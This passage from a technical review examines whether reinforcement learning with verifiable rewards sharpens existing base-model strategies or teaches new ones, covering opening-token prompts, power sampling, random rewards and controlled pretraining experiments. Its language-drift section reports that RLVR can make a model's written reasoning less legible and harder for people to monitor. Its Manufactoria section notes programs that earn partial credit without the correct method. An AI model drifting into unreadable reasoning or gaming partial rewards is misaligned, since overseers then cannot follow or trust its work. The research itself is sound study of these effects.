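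The researchers chose this opening without looking at any correct answers. They took 20 openings that the model was likely to produce, used each one to sample 16 responses to each of 30 training problems, and kept the one whose responses agreed most on the final answer. Random tokens didn't have the same effect, with five random pairs scoring between 27% and 42%. Some other openings made responses about twice as long as "Okay" did, yet scored below the unaided model, so length alone doesn't explain the gain.

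The base model began 29% of 2,000 unaided responses with the period and blank line, and 72% of those were correct. It began another 56% with a period and a single line break, and only 25% of those were correct. On the 340 problems where the model used both the blank line and some other opening, responses with the blank line were correct 47 percentage points more often than the rest. This suggests that the gap isn't only due to the model using the blank line more often on easier problems.

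Wang and colleagues also ran GRPO for 300 steps on the MATH training set. Training raised the probability of the "Okay" opening from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo-3-7B, and that of "Alright," from 0.04 to 0.58 in Qwen3-14B. Supplying the opening before any training matched about 100 steps of ordinary GRPO for Olmo and 50 for Qwen. Further training with the opening in place added little.

The researchers measured the KL divergence between the trained and base models' next-token distributions at each position. It peaked at the first two tokens and stayed small afterward. But small differences add up over a long response. Raising one option's probability from 0.14 to 0.65 contributes about 0.7 to the divergence, while an average of 0.001 over the next 1,000 tokens would contribute 1.

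A second experiment is more direct. The researchers let one model write the opening, up to two tokens past the first blank line, and the other model continue:

| Opening | Continuation | MATH-500 pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 41.7% |
| Base | RL | 43.7% |
| RL | RL | 75.1% |
| RL | Base | 77.7% |

The second row may understate what the RL model learned about later steps, because a base response can already contain an answer before its first blank line. In the last row, which doesn't have this problem, the base model matched the RL model on MATH-500 when given the right start, without any of the RL model's changes to later steps.

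### Harder problems and other models

Pass@1 on MATH-500 is the most favorable measure for the opening. These are the values of pass@1 and pass@16 for Olmo-3-7B on five mathematics benchmarks, with the institute's released RL model for comparison:

| Benchmark | Base | Base with opening | RL model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 42.2% / 94.0% | 77.9% / 95.4% | 75.0% / 97.6% |
| AMC 2023 | 30.9% / 87.4% | 59.5% / 92.4% | 66.2% / 93.7% |
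| OlympiadBench | 24.7% / 61.8% | 36.5% / 62.6% | 41.6% / 67.7% |
| AIME 2024 | 12.0% / 51.9% | 23.3% / 56.6% | 35.2% / 68.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 11.8% / 41.5% | 22.7% / 44.2% | 30.0% / 57.1% |

On AIME 2024, the opening recovered only about half of the gain in pass@1. RL also raised pass@16 by about 16 points on each AIME, while the opening raised it by 3 to 5. The pass@16 estimates are uncertain by about 8 points, but RL produced the larger gain in both years. The released model seems to have learned something on hard problems that the opening does not bring out of the base model.

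Wang and colleagues acknowledge that longer, multi-stage training may add abilities that openings can't elicit. Their own runs could hardly have tested this, since they covered the 7,500 MATH problems only about 1.3 times and cut responses off at 4,096 tokens.

The opening also raised coverage in Qwen3-14B. Pass@16 on AIME 2024 rose from 37.9% to 61.5%, compared with 57.5% for the version trained with GRPO. A base model's coverage therefore depends partly on how its responses start. If researchers sample the base model with an unhelpful prompt, they may count a problem as a discovery when the base model could have solved it with two extra tokens.

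The accuracy of RL-trained models can also depend on the prompt. The researchers' GRPO version of Olmo-3-32B scored 89.7% on MATH-500 with the prompt used in training and 54.3% with a different one. Adding an opening to the second prompt raised its score to 92.4%. Much of what this model learned in training was how to begin its answer after one particular prompt.

No opening tested helped Llama-3.1-8B appreciably. With the prompt used for Olmo, the grading program could find no answer in 94% of Llama's responses. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the base model in many of the earlier experiments, already writes out its solutions. It scored 63% without an added opening, and the best opening tested added less than 3 points, so a better opening is unlikely to explain most of RLVR's gains on that model.

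### Making "Chicken" work

"Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces in Olmo's mid-training data, a selected set of text used late in pretraining. To find out whether this association gives the word its effect, Wang and colleagues repeated part of the mid-training on three versions of the same 10 billion tokens. One was unedited. In the second, they replaced "okay" with "chicken" everywhere. The third kept that change and also replaced the label "Question:" with "Okay," at the start of paragraphs in a collection of short questions and answers. MATH-500 pass@1 was as follows:

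| Opening | Unedited | "Okay" renamed | Renamed, with "Okay" before questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8% | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| "Okay" | 31.9% | 38.3% | 0.2% |
| "Chicken" | 2.4% | 37.2% | 40.1% |

On one algebra problem, the opening "Chicken" led the model trained on the unedited text to make up a question about chicken nuggets, while the model trained after the renaming solved the problem. "Okay" still worked after the renaming because it had already helped before mid-training. With the third version, "Okay" led the model to write an unrelated question. When the researchers renamed the word throughout the full 100 billion tokens of mid-training, "Chicken" reached 76.9%, about the same as "Okay".

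The word labels a kind of text, and the model continues with more of it. Olmo's base model had therefore already been trained on long solutions before any RL, which may be why it needs so little prompting. A base model without such data might have more to learn from RLVR. A small amount of such data can be enough, though. In SmolLM3-3B, reasoning traces made up only 0.55% of the tokens in the final training stage, and replacing the word with "Chicken" there raised accuracy when the model was prompted with "Chicken" from 1.1% to 11.7%.

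### Small changes inside the model

The opening can also come from a small change to the weights. Wang and colleagues edited a single matrix $W$ in the model's last layer. Let $G$ be the gradient of the opening's log-probability with respect to $W$, and let $C$ be the average of $hh^\top$ over ordinary text, where $h$ is the layer's input. For a given amount of disturbance to the layer's output on ordinary text, the edit that raises the opening's probability fastest is

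$$\Delta W \propto G\,C^{-1}$$

The researchers computed $G$ from ten training problems and scaled the edit until the opening had a probability of 0.95. Without RL, both Olmo-3-7B and Qwen3-14B then scored about as well as when they were given the opening. Olmo's perplexity on ordinary web text rose by 0.04%, compared with 0.41% after RL.

The edited matrix is the last one before the output scores, so the edit can change only which token the model favors next, not how the rest of the network processes a given text. This was enough to recover the gain on MATH-500.

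The researchers restricted the GRPO update to at most 64 independent directions per matrix. In the matrices they examined, one or two directions produced most of the update's effect at the first generated token. In the later layers, these directions favored "Okay" and line breaks. Other directions may matter later in the solution, since the researchers measured only the first token, where the model just has to decide how to open the response.

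Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) report in *Thinking Sparks!* that training for reasoning makes new attention heads emerge, meaning that heads already present in the base model become important. An attention head is a component that carries information from earlier tokens to the current position. The researchers traced a circuit, the set of components that contributes most to a chosen output, before and after training, and called a head emergent if it appeared only in the later circuit.

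In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, supervised fine-tuning added many attention heads to the circuit, and most of them stayed. GRPO added fewer heads, which entered and left the circuit as the reward fluctuated. Park and colleagues conclude that GRPO mainly improves how the model uses existing pathways, which agrees with the results on openings.

Their tests of what the heads do gave mixed results. They took the heads that emerged during 100 steps of GRPO on GSM8K and changed the strength of the same heads in the base model. Strengthening them by 30% raised the MATH score from 56 to 60, but halving their strength raised it to 63. In a distilled 7-billion-parameter model, switching off the supposed reasoning heads raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 40.0% to 53.3%. The method may also have picked out something simpler than reasoning. The researchers found the circuits by contrasting typical openings of responses,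 such as "Okay, so I have this problem" and "To determine", so some of the emergent heads may help to produce the opening.

### Sampling from a sharpened base model

If RLVR only sharpens the base model, it should be possible to write down a sharpened distribution and sample from it without training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this with the power distribution, which raises the base probability of each complete response to a power α and rescales the results:

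$$p_\alpha(y) = \frac{p(y)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'} p(y')^\alpha}$$

At α = 4, the value used for reasoning tasks, a response twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. The resulting distribution is the optimal policy derived earlier for a model rewarded for its own confidence, with β = 1/3. Sampling from it therefore helps only if the responses the model is more confident in are more likely to be correct.

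Sampling at a temperature of 1/4 also raises probabilities to the fourth power, but it does so one token at a time, regardless of what follows. Suppose a first step A leads to one solution with a probability of 0.40, and a first step B leads to three solutions with probabilities of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.10. Low-temperature sampling gives A a weight of $0.40^4$ and B a weight of $0.60^4$, so it chooses A 16% of the time. The power distribution gives A the same weight but B a weight of $0.25^4 + 0.25^4 + 0.10^4$, so it chooses A 76% of the time. The power distribution therefore favors a step that leads to one likely solution over a step that leads to several less likely ones.

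The sum in the denominator runs over every possible response, so nobody can compute it. Karan and Du therefore use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only the ratio of two responses' probabilities:

1. The model writes 192 tokens at a temperature of 1/4.
2. The algorithm picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from there on.
3. The algorithm accepts the new text $y'$ in place of the old text $y$ with probability $\min\left(1, \frac{p(y')^\alpha\, q(y \mid y')}{p(y)^\alpha\, q(y' \mid y)}\right)$, where $q(y' \mid y)$ is the probability of proposing $y'$ when the current text is $y$.
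4. After ten attempted rewrites, the model adds another 192 tokens, and the process repeats until the response ends or reaches 3,072 tokens.

With enough rewrites, the samples would follow the power distribution. Ten rewrites approximate it and require generating about 8.8 times the usual number of tokens on MATH-500.

Karan and Du compared this with GRPO on the MATH training set. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they report these single-attempt scores on MATH-500, HumanEval (programming) and GPQA (multiple-choice science questions):

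| Method | MATH-500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Power sampling recovers 87% of GRPO's gain on MATH-500, but low temperature alone recovers 67%. Power sampling's largest advantage over GRPO was on HumanEval with Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, where it scored 73.2% and GRPO scored 13.4%. However, GRPO had lowered that model's score from 21.3%, so it was a weak baseline here.

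On MATH-500, power sampling had a higher pass@k than GRPO at every $k$ above 1. It also had a higher pass@k than the base model until the two converged at large $k$. Power sampling therefore made correct responses more frequent without the loss of coverage that often accompanies RLVR, but it didn't increase coverage at large $k$. Sharpening should produce this pattern if likely responses are usually correct.

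*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found much smaller benefits from power sampling. On MATH-500, it added 2.4 to 3.5 points to the scores of three base models, or 18% to 27% of the gain from RL. The paper's ordinary samples already used a temperature of 0.6, which probably explains part of the difference from Karan and Du's result. With eight samples per problem, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 400 of the 500 problems using power sampling and 408 using ordinary sampling.

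Power sampling did not consistently improve scores on AIME. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 9.6% on AIME 2024 with power sampling and 10.0% without it, while its RL-trained version scored 23.1%. The share of AIME responses that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%, and the share with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%.

The approximation could be causing this failure. In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that the algorithm wastes computation by choosing positions uniformly, because the power distribution differs from the base model mainly at a few uncertain points. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a sampler for the same distribution that is 7 to 40 times faster and about as accurate, but its reported tests do not include AIME. A better sampler might do better or worse on AIME. It could do worse because language models tend to give repetitive text a high probability,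 so sampling more exactly from the power distribution could produce more repetition.

### Rewards that carry no information

Power sampling never checks an answer, and RL can apparently raise scores without a meaningful check too. Wang and colleagues cite *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) as showing that even random rewards can improve reasoning in some models, by promoting behaviors that pretraining had already made likely.

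This is surprising, because if rewards are unrelated to the responses, each response's advantage averages zero. GRPO's clipping rule could still give such training a direction when the algorithm makes several updates from one batch. Once a token's probability has crossed a clipping limit, only updates that push it back have an effect. A very likely token can fall below the lower limit and get pushed back up, but, as noted earlier, it can never reach the upper limit, so clipping never leads to it being pushed back down. A rare token can cross either limit. Random rewards would then, on average, favor tokens that were already likely.

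When random rewards strengthen a model's likely behavior, the effect on accuracy depends on what that behavior is. In Olmo-3-7B, the most likely opening was a period followed by a single line break, with probability 0.38, and responses that began this way were usually wrong. Random rewards that strengthened this opening would lower accuracy. When a model's likely behavior is also good, a rise in accuracy after RLVR is weak evidence that the model learned anything from the verifier. A run with random rewards would show how much of the rise depends on correct feedback.

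Contamination is another possible explanation. If the pretraining text contained test problems with their solutions, training that only made the model more confident could help it recall them. This is a particular concern for the Qwen2.5 models because of the earlier suspicion that their pretraining text joined questions to answers.

The studies of small interventions offer only weak checks for memorization. When Olmo-3-7B started a new line with "Answer" on MATH-500, it was right 14% of the time, so it had not memorized most of the final answers. It could still have memorized worked solutions. Memorization should help more on older problems, which have had more time to enter pretraining data, but Qwen3-4B-Base scored 8.9% on AIME 2022 and 2023 and 11.2% on the two later years. However, the years may differ in difficulty. Problems written after the model's training data was collected would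 be a better test.

### What the opening leaves out

To look beyond the opening, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO for 460 steps on competition mathematics, after removing problems that duplicated AIME 2022 or 2023. On the 120 problems of AIME 2022 to 2025, pass@1 rose from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then tried to recover this gain by intervening while the base model generated its answers.

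In their main intervention, both models read the text so far at every step. If they disagree about the most likely next token, the decoder uses the RL model's choice. Otherwise it samples from the base model. As a control, the researchers supplied the same opening word, "Alright", and used the base model's own most likely token wherever the two disagreed:

| Method | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
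| Base model | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| Same, with the base model's top token at disagreements | 14.7% | 36.7% |
| RL model's top token at disagreements | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| RL model | 19.3% | 40.0% |

The opening recovers 35% of the gain in pass@1, and the RL model's later choices add more than half of the total gain. Taking the most likely token, as in the control, does little, so most of this second part depends on which token the RL model chooses. In Wang and colleagues' tests, however, an opening alone was enough for Qwen3-14B to match its RL version on AIME 2024. Their RL run was shorter and used a different training set, and the models differ in size, so the two results don't show which factor matters.

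The "few decisions" in the paper's title are the tokens that the decoder takes from the RL model. They make up only about 4% of the total, but that is still about 250 tokens in an average response of 6,200. Because these tokens come from a trained model, the experiment shows where the gain arises but not that the base model could have supplied it.

The researchers examined the borrowed tokens in 38 correct responses to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. Ordinary changes of wording made up 75% of the replacements, and opening or pause words such as "Wait" only 2%. The RL model writes "Wait" far more often than its base. But when the researchers made the base model write it according to a fixed rule, without the RL model's selectivity about when to use it, pass@1 fell to 4.5%.

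With 256 attempts per problem, the base model solved 61.6% of the problems and the RL model 61.4%, so by the usual comparison RL had added nothing to coverage. The combined decoder solved 67.5%. The 95% confidence interval for its lead over the RL model was 0.8 to 11.0 points, but the interval for its lead over the base model just included zero. An RL model's own coverage can therefore understate the value of the choices it has learned. Zhang and colleagues caution that the base model might still produce the same solutions in more attempts.

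## Experiments in which the model's prior training is known

Sampling a base model can't show that a solution is beyond it, because the solution might appear in the next batch. Researchers who chose the model's training data don't have to infer its abilities from samples. They can leave a skill out of the data, or add a known amount of it, and see what RL does in each case.

Some researchers pretrain small models from scratch. Others take a published model and teach it an invented task that its pretraining data is very unlikely to have contained. The second method gives less control, because the model already has abilities the researchers don't know about, but it is practical for larger models.

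### One format out of several

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters on mathematical text and up to three collections of solved problems. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 contain solutions written as code, each with its own conventions, and OpenMathInstruct2 contains solutions in prose, so the researchers could tell which collection a response imitated. They then trained the models with PPO on the GSM8K training questions.

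A 150-million-parameter model pretrained on all three collections switched almost entirely to the TinyGSM format within its first pass through the questions, and its pass@1 rose most during the same period. The accuracy of the majority answer among 64 samples rose by about 5%, while pass@64 fell slightly toward the end.

This switch would not happen at the penalized optimum derived earlier, because each format would keep its share of the correct responses. In another mixture, the model began with 62% of its responses in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format. If the first format was right 10% of the time and the second 30%, OpenMathInstruct1 would still account for about 42% of the responses in these two formats at the optimum. In the actual run, TinyGSM took over. However, a small model can't make every response correct. If it can't become more accurate in either format,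 it earns the most reward by always using the more accurate one, so this takeover is consistent with maximizing reward under limited capacity.

A second run does not fit that explanation. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the model started with a similar mix of formats, and its TinyGSM responses were still more accurate. But PPO moved the model to the OpenMathInstruct1 format, and the model ended up less accurate than the first one. They call this a failure mode of RL. In most of their runs, the format that became dominant was the one that was most accurate at the start.

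The outcome also depended on model size. With the same three collections, the 1-billion-parameter model converged on prose instead of TinyGSM code and reached a higher final accuracy than the small model. Before RL, prose had been its least common format and had been less accurate than TinyGSM code. Sampling this base model would have shown that it could write prose solutions, but neither their frequency nor their accuracy would have predicted that RL would favor them.

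A stronger KL penalty (β = 0.01 instead of 0.001) preserved some variety in the small model's solutions. The model still wrote some solutions in prose, it reached about the same pass@1, and its pass@64 did not fall.

Choosing a format accounted for only part of the improvement. A model pretrained on TinyGSM alone also gained accuracy, while its responses increasingly followed that collection's conventions. The 1-billion-parameter models also improved on MATH-500, although their reinforcement learning used only the easier GSM8K questions. The model pretrained on all three collections went from 33.4% to 43.8%, and the one pretrained on TinyGSM without the other two went from 4.8% to 9.6%. On recent AIME problems, pass@1 hardly changed, but pass@64 improved.

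The setup of these experiments favors sharpening. The pretraining collections were generated partly from GSM8K's training questions, so the models had already seen many close variants of the problems used in RL. A response in a familiar format may also contain an unfamiliar sequence of steps, which tracking formats would not detect.

### Matching strategies to problems

Models do not always converge on one format. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, taught Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct two ways to solve arithmetic problems. In these problems, invented symbols stand for the numbers 0 to 10, and results wrap around at 11. An evaluation problem gives a starting number and a list of operations, and asks for the result. For example, starting from 7, adding 3 gives 10, adding 10 gives 9, and multiplying by 4 gives 3. An inversion problem gives the operations and the result,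 and asks for the starting number.

Forward reasoning applies the operations in order, which suits evaluation problems. Backward reasoning undoes them from the end, which suits inversion problems. Either method can solve both types, but the method less suited to a problem requires the model to build and solve an equation. The researchers fine-tuned models on forward solutions, backward solutions, or an equal mixture of both, using problems with two to five operations. All three kinds of model reached about 80% accuracy. The researchers then ran GRPO on problems with six to nine operations.

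The forward-only models leveled off at about 60% on the longer problems and the backward-only models at about 50%. Both showed essentially no improvement on the problem type that didn't suit their method. The models that knew both methods reached at least 95% on both types. They had learned to use forward reasoning for evaluation and backward reasoning for inversion.

The algebra and geometry example used earlier to explain falling coverage assumed that a model uses the same mixture of strategies on every problem. Here the model matched the strategy to the problem, so it could improve on one problem type without getting worse on the other. When the researchers raised the share of evaluation problems in the training set to 75% or 90%, the share of forward reasoning rose to match. A behavior can therefore become more frequent in training simply because it suits more of the training problems.

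Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new strategy emerge in any run. The models fine-tuned on one method never learned the other, even though it would have raised their reward.

### Composing string functions

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model that knows two functions separately can learn through RL to apply one after the other.

Suppose $f$ moves the first letter of a string to the end, $g$ repeats the last letter, and $h$ reverses the string. The prompt gives only the functions' names and asks for the value of $g(f(\text{cat}))$. The model has to remember that $f$ turns "cat" into "atc" and $g$ turns "atc" into "atcc". The order matters, because $f(g(\text{cat}))$ is "attc". A problem of depth three, $h(g(f(\text{cat})))$, has the answer "ccta". The experimenters invented the names, so the model can't have learned their meanings from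 its pretraining text, and it is very unlikely to guess a long output string.

The model first learned the individual functions through fine-tuning, then trained with RL on either single functions or compositions. The data released with *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* includes 118,000 fine-tuning examples, 500,000 RL problems at each of depths one and two, and a test set labeled level 8.

Yuan and colleagues found that a model trained with RL on compositions of two functions could solve compositions it had not trained on, including ones with more than two functions. RL on single functions did not teach the model to compose them, and supervised training on the same compositional data did not produce this generalization. They conclude that RL can teach a new skill by combining old ones, provided that the training problems reward the combination.

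Accuracy would fall with depth even if the model composed functions perfectly. If it gets each function right 90% of the time, it solves 81% of problems at depth two and 43% at depth eight. A decline is therefore evidence that the model fails to compose functions only if it is steeper than errors on single functions would produce.

Later work supports the advantage of compositional training. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on composed tasks improved the individual skills too, while training on individual skills did not reliably help with tasks that combined them. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) reuses 24 of the string functions and defines a new problem as one whose combination of functions appears in neither the fine-tuning data nor the RL data. RL again improved performance on new combinations,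 while supervised fine-tuning often limited models to the kinds of reasoning they had been shown.

Another result makes the contrast between RL and supervised training less clear. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) measured accuracy on 512 held-out string problems of depth four. Direct RL stayed below 3%. When the problems used all 21 functions, a supervised warm-up on compositions reached about 40%, and subsequent RL raised this to about 50%. With only the 11 functions that preserve a string's length, accuracy was 48% after the warm-up and 61% after RL. Direct RL had up to twice as many training tokens, so most of the gain came from the supervised examples.

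Part of the disagreement may come from how often the model succeeds before RL. At depth two, a model that knows both functions may sometimes chain them correctly, which gives RL correct rollouts to reinforce. At depth four, correct rollouts are much rarer, as in the earlier six-step example, so the model needs easier compositions or written solutions to start learning.

The shape of a composition matters as well as its depth. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studies Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target, and represents each solution as a tree. The expression $(a+b)\times(c-d)$ is balanced because its two halves are equally complex, while $a-(b\times(c+d))$ is heavy on the right. After RL, models solved puzzles with more numbers than they had trained on and used tree shapes they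 had not seen. They mastered shallow, balanced trees first and remained unreliable on right-heavy ones. This may be because a model writing a right-heavy expression from left to right has to commit to the outer operation before working out the inner one.

### Starting from zero

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, chose a task that the starting model never solved. It comes from Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots. Each robot carries a string of colored tape. One type of component removes the color at the front of the string and routes the robot according to that color, and another adds a color to the end. The researchers created new puzzles and a text language for writing the factories, so neither could have been in any model's training data.

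In the HAS family of puzzles, the factory must accept every robot whose tape contains a given pattern. For the pattern red-blue on a two-color tape, two removing components are enough. The first discards blue squares until it finds a red one, then sends the robot to the second. The second discards any further red squares and accepts the robot when it finds a blue one. Longer patterns such as green-green-red-blue-blue need more components, and the program must track how much of the pattern it has matched.

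Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an already fine-tuned model, solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each, which suggests an average success rate below about one in 4,300. Ordinary GRPO, which rewarded a program only if it passed all its tests, made no progress.

The researchers then rewarded the model for the fraction of tests each program passed. With this dense reward, the model improved for about 100 steps and then stopped, with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing every test. A program can earn partial credit without using the right method. For example, a program that accepts every robot passes every test in which the correct answer is to accept.

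At this point they switched back to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of programs passed all their tests. Then the success rate rose abruptly, and the trained model eventually solved essentially the whole test set. Sun and colleagues call this grokking, a term for a sudden jump in performance after a long period of little visible progress.

The model probably received some reward during the plateau. Each step used 48 puzzles and 16 rollouts per puzzle, or 768 programs, so a success rate of even 0.1% would produce a correct program in most steps. Gradual reinforcement can also cause a sudden rise. In the earlier simplified model, in which each response has its own logit, suppose one response is correct and many wrong responses share the remaining probability. The success rate $p$ then grows at roughly $p^2(1-p)^2$, and going from 0.1% to 1% takes about 89% of the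 time needed to go from 0.1% to 50%.

The evidence that the model found a new strategy is that the starting model solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts, while the trained model solved nearly all of them. The abrupt improvement alone does not show this, because the same curve would appear if training reinforced a solution that the starting model already produced on rare occasions.

The model could also get past zero on HAS without partial credit, by training on other puzzles first. The researchers trained it on basic Manufactoria puzzles and then on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty. The model went on to master HAS after training on puzzles about matching repeated patterns, but puzzles that treated the tape as a binary number did not prepare it for HAS. On a harder family, PREPEND, the partial-credit reward rose a little and leveled off, and the model never wrote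 a fully correct program.

A second set of experiments measured transfer. The model learned to write programs that simulate bouncing balls, with 1,000 basic problems for each of six separate features, such as gravity or a rotating container. This time its initial success rate was not zero, so the researchers used the all-or-nothing reward from the start. The success rate in training jumped to about 70% near step 200. They then tested the model on three kinds of unfamiliar problem:

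| Test problems | Success after RL |
|---|---|
| Basic problems like those in training | 70–85% |
| Same features, easy level | 50–75% |
| Same features, medium level | 15–50% |
| Same features, hard level | Below 10% |
| New combinations of two features | 60–70% |
| Different kinds of motion | Near zero |

The model had solved almost none of the combined problems before RL. The last row includes problems whose starting conditions make a ball repeat the same path forever. Solving these requires a different idea from simulating one collision after another.

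*OMEGA* (2025), an earlier benchmark by some of the same researchers, found much weaker composition in mathematics. After RL, models often exceeded 69% on individual skills but usually failed when a problem required two together, and they stayed near zero on problems that needed a new strategy. Sun and colleagues suggest that programmers can often combine two features by merging code, whereas mathematicians may have to invent a step that connects two methods. The bouncing-ball task also gives weaker evidence of novelty than Manufactoria, because it was already a popular informal test for language models, so their training data may include many such programs.

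### How much the model needs to know beforehand

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, controlled both pretraining and RL. They generated arithmetic word problems from graphs in which each quantity depends on others, and measured difficulty by the number of operations. The same graph could become a story about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. They pretrained a 100-million-parameter model on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations.

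A response counted as correct only if every intermediate step and the final answer matched the graph. This largely rules out the lucky guesses that complicate pass@k comparisons on AIME.

The pretrained model solved nearly all the problems in its training range within 128 attempts. It solved some of the problems that required 11 to 14 operations, and almost none that required 15 to 20. The researchers ran GRPO separately on four ranges of difficulty, with 200,000 samples in each run.

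On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL raised pass@1 but not pass@128, whichever range the model was trained on. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 on both harder ranges, by as much as 42 percentage points. RL on problems that were too easy or too hard did not produce comparable gains. Zhang and colleagues call the productive range the model's "edge of competence", where it usually fails on one attempt but sometimes succeeds when given many.

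The gains on problems with 15 to 20 operations are the stronger evidence for discovery. At 11 to 14 operations, the base model already solved some problems within 128 attempts, so part of the improvement there could be sharpening. At 15 to 20, it solved almost none, and the successful RL run did not train on any problems that long, so the model had to extend what it learned on shorter ones.

Another experiment varied how much the model saw of one kind of story before RL. Pretraining included problems of up to 20 operations in a first kind of story, but only two-operation problems in a second kind. RL then trained on both kinds equally, with problems of 2 to 20 operations. When the second kind made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, RL did not transfer the longer reasoning to it. When it made up 1%, the model could solve even 20-operation problems of that kind after RL.

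If the percentages refer to tokens, 1% is about 100 million tokens, or one for every parameter in the model, and the 0.1% that proved insufficient is about 10 million. These experiments don't show whether a larger model would need the same percentage, the same number of tokens, or neither.

The researchers also compared RL with mid-training on written solutions to problems of 11 to 14 operations. With total computation fixed, spending most of it on mid-training and a little on RL gave the best pass@1 on problems of that length. On problems of 15 to 20 operations, which were longer than any in the written solutions, spending most of the computation on RL worked better, but combining it with mid-training still beat RL alone by 10.8%.

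Zhang and colleagues argue that earlier studies disagreed because pretraining covered their tasks to different degrees. Studies that found only sharpening, such as the one by Yue and colleagues, used mathematics and coding problems that pretraining covers well, while studies that found discovery used tasks with little coverage. The controlled results support this explanation, but they don't establish how thoroughly pretraining covered any particular real benchmark.

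### Language drift

If RL can produce new reasoning, it might also produce new ways of writing that reasoning down. Reasoning models sometimes write strange or unreadable text before a correct answer, which makes their reasoning harder for people to monitor. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) proposes that this happens when a model cannot solve the training problems with behavior it already has.

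They define language drift as the average KL divergence from human language to the model:

$$\text{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[D_{KL}\big(P_{HL}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

Here $P_{HL}$ is an idealized distribution of human reasoning and answers for the prompt $x$. The first theorem states that RLVR puts no upper limit on this divergence. The proof uses a sequence of models that put more and more probability on the correct answer preceded by the least human-like reasoning possible. The verifier checks only the answer, so the reward never falls, but the divergence grows without limit. A second theorem states that the divergence does have a finite limit under supervised fine-tuning, which must keep the model reasonably close to a fixed set of written examples.

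The first theorem shows that the reward permits drift, but it doesn't show that training causes it. Many of the policies that answer correctly also reason in plain English, and a model that starts from human text may be more likely to reach one of those.

Their third theorem makes the stronger claim that any fixed limit on drift also limits the reward a model can achieve. But their definition of drift includes changes in the answers. Suppose people write clear reasoning and reach the right answer 90% of the time, while a model writes the same reasoning and reaches it 99.9% of the time. The divergence is 0.37. At 99.9999% accuracy it is 1.06, and at 100% it is infinite, because the model never makes mistakes that people sometimes make. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the divergence can come entirely from the answers, but they argue that on tasks people struggle with, better answers after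 unchanged reasoning would mean that the words had changed their meaning. The theorem is about the limit of perfect reward, and in this example a very small loss of accuracy keeps the drift low.

The experiment compared RLVR with supervised fine-tuning on GSM8K, using three small pretrained models and five runs of each method per model. To measure legibility, the researchers gave three other language models part of the reasoning without the question and asked them to predict the answer that the trained model would give. In the last column below, a negative number means that the reasoning was less legible after RLVR than after supervised training:

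| Model | Base accuracy | After RLVR | After supervised training | Legibility difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 |

The base accuracy counts responses whose first or last answer was right, because before training the models often solved the problem and then invented another one. Qwen could gain much of its reward just by learning to stop after solving the problem. Its reasoning remained about as legible under RLVR as under supervised training, while the other two models' reasoning became less legible. The differences persisted when the researchers compared checkpoints with similar accuracy.

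Separate RLVR runs of Llama and Gemma were also worse at predicting one another's answers than separate supervised runs. Sullivan and Koller infer that each run drifted in a different direction. If so, a second model trained on the same problems might not reliably interpret the first one's reasoning.

The study treats the low base accuracy of Llama and Gemma as a sign that these models had to discover new behavior. Low accuracy alone does not meet this report's definition of discovery, which depends on repeated sampling. RLVR used groups of at least 64 rollouts. If every problem had the average success rate, a group of 64 would contain a correct response 99% of the time for Llama and 86% for Gemma. The base models may have been unable to solve some individual problems, but the study did not measure pass@k, so its results link drift to low initial accuracy rather than to discovery.

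With only three models, other differences between them could also explain the pattern. The supervised models imitated clear written solutions, so they started with an advantage in legibility. All three models are also small, and their drift was much milder than in some frontier models, where researchers have reported unreadable passages.

### Conditions for discovery

The clearest cases of discovery in these experiments are the longer word problems and the Manufactoria puzzles. In both, the starting model almost never succeeded in 128 attempts, and RL made success common. The string-function experiments also suggest discovery. All three share several conditions that were missing in the experiments where RL only sharpened existing strategies.

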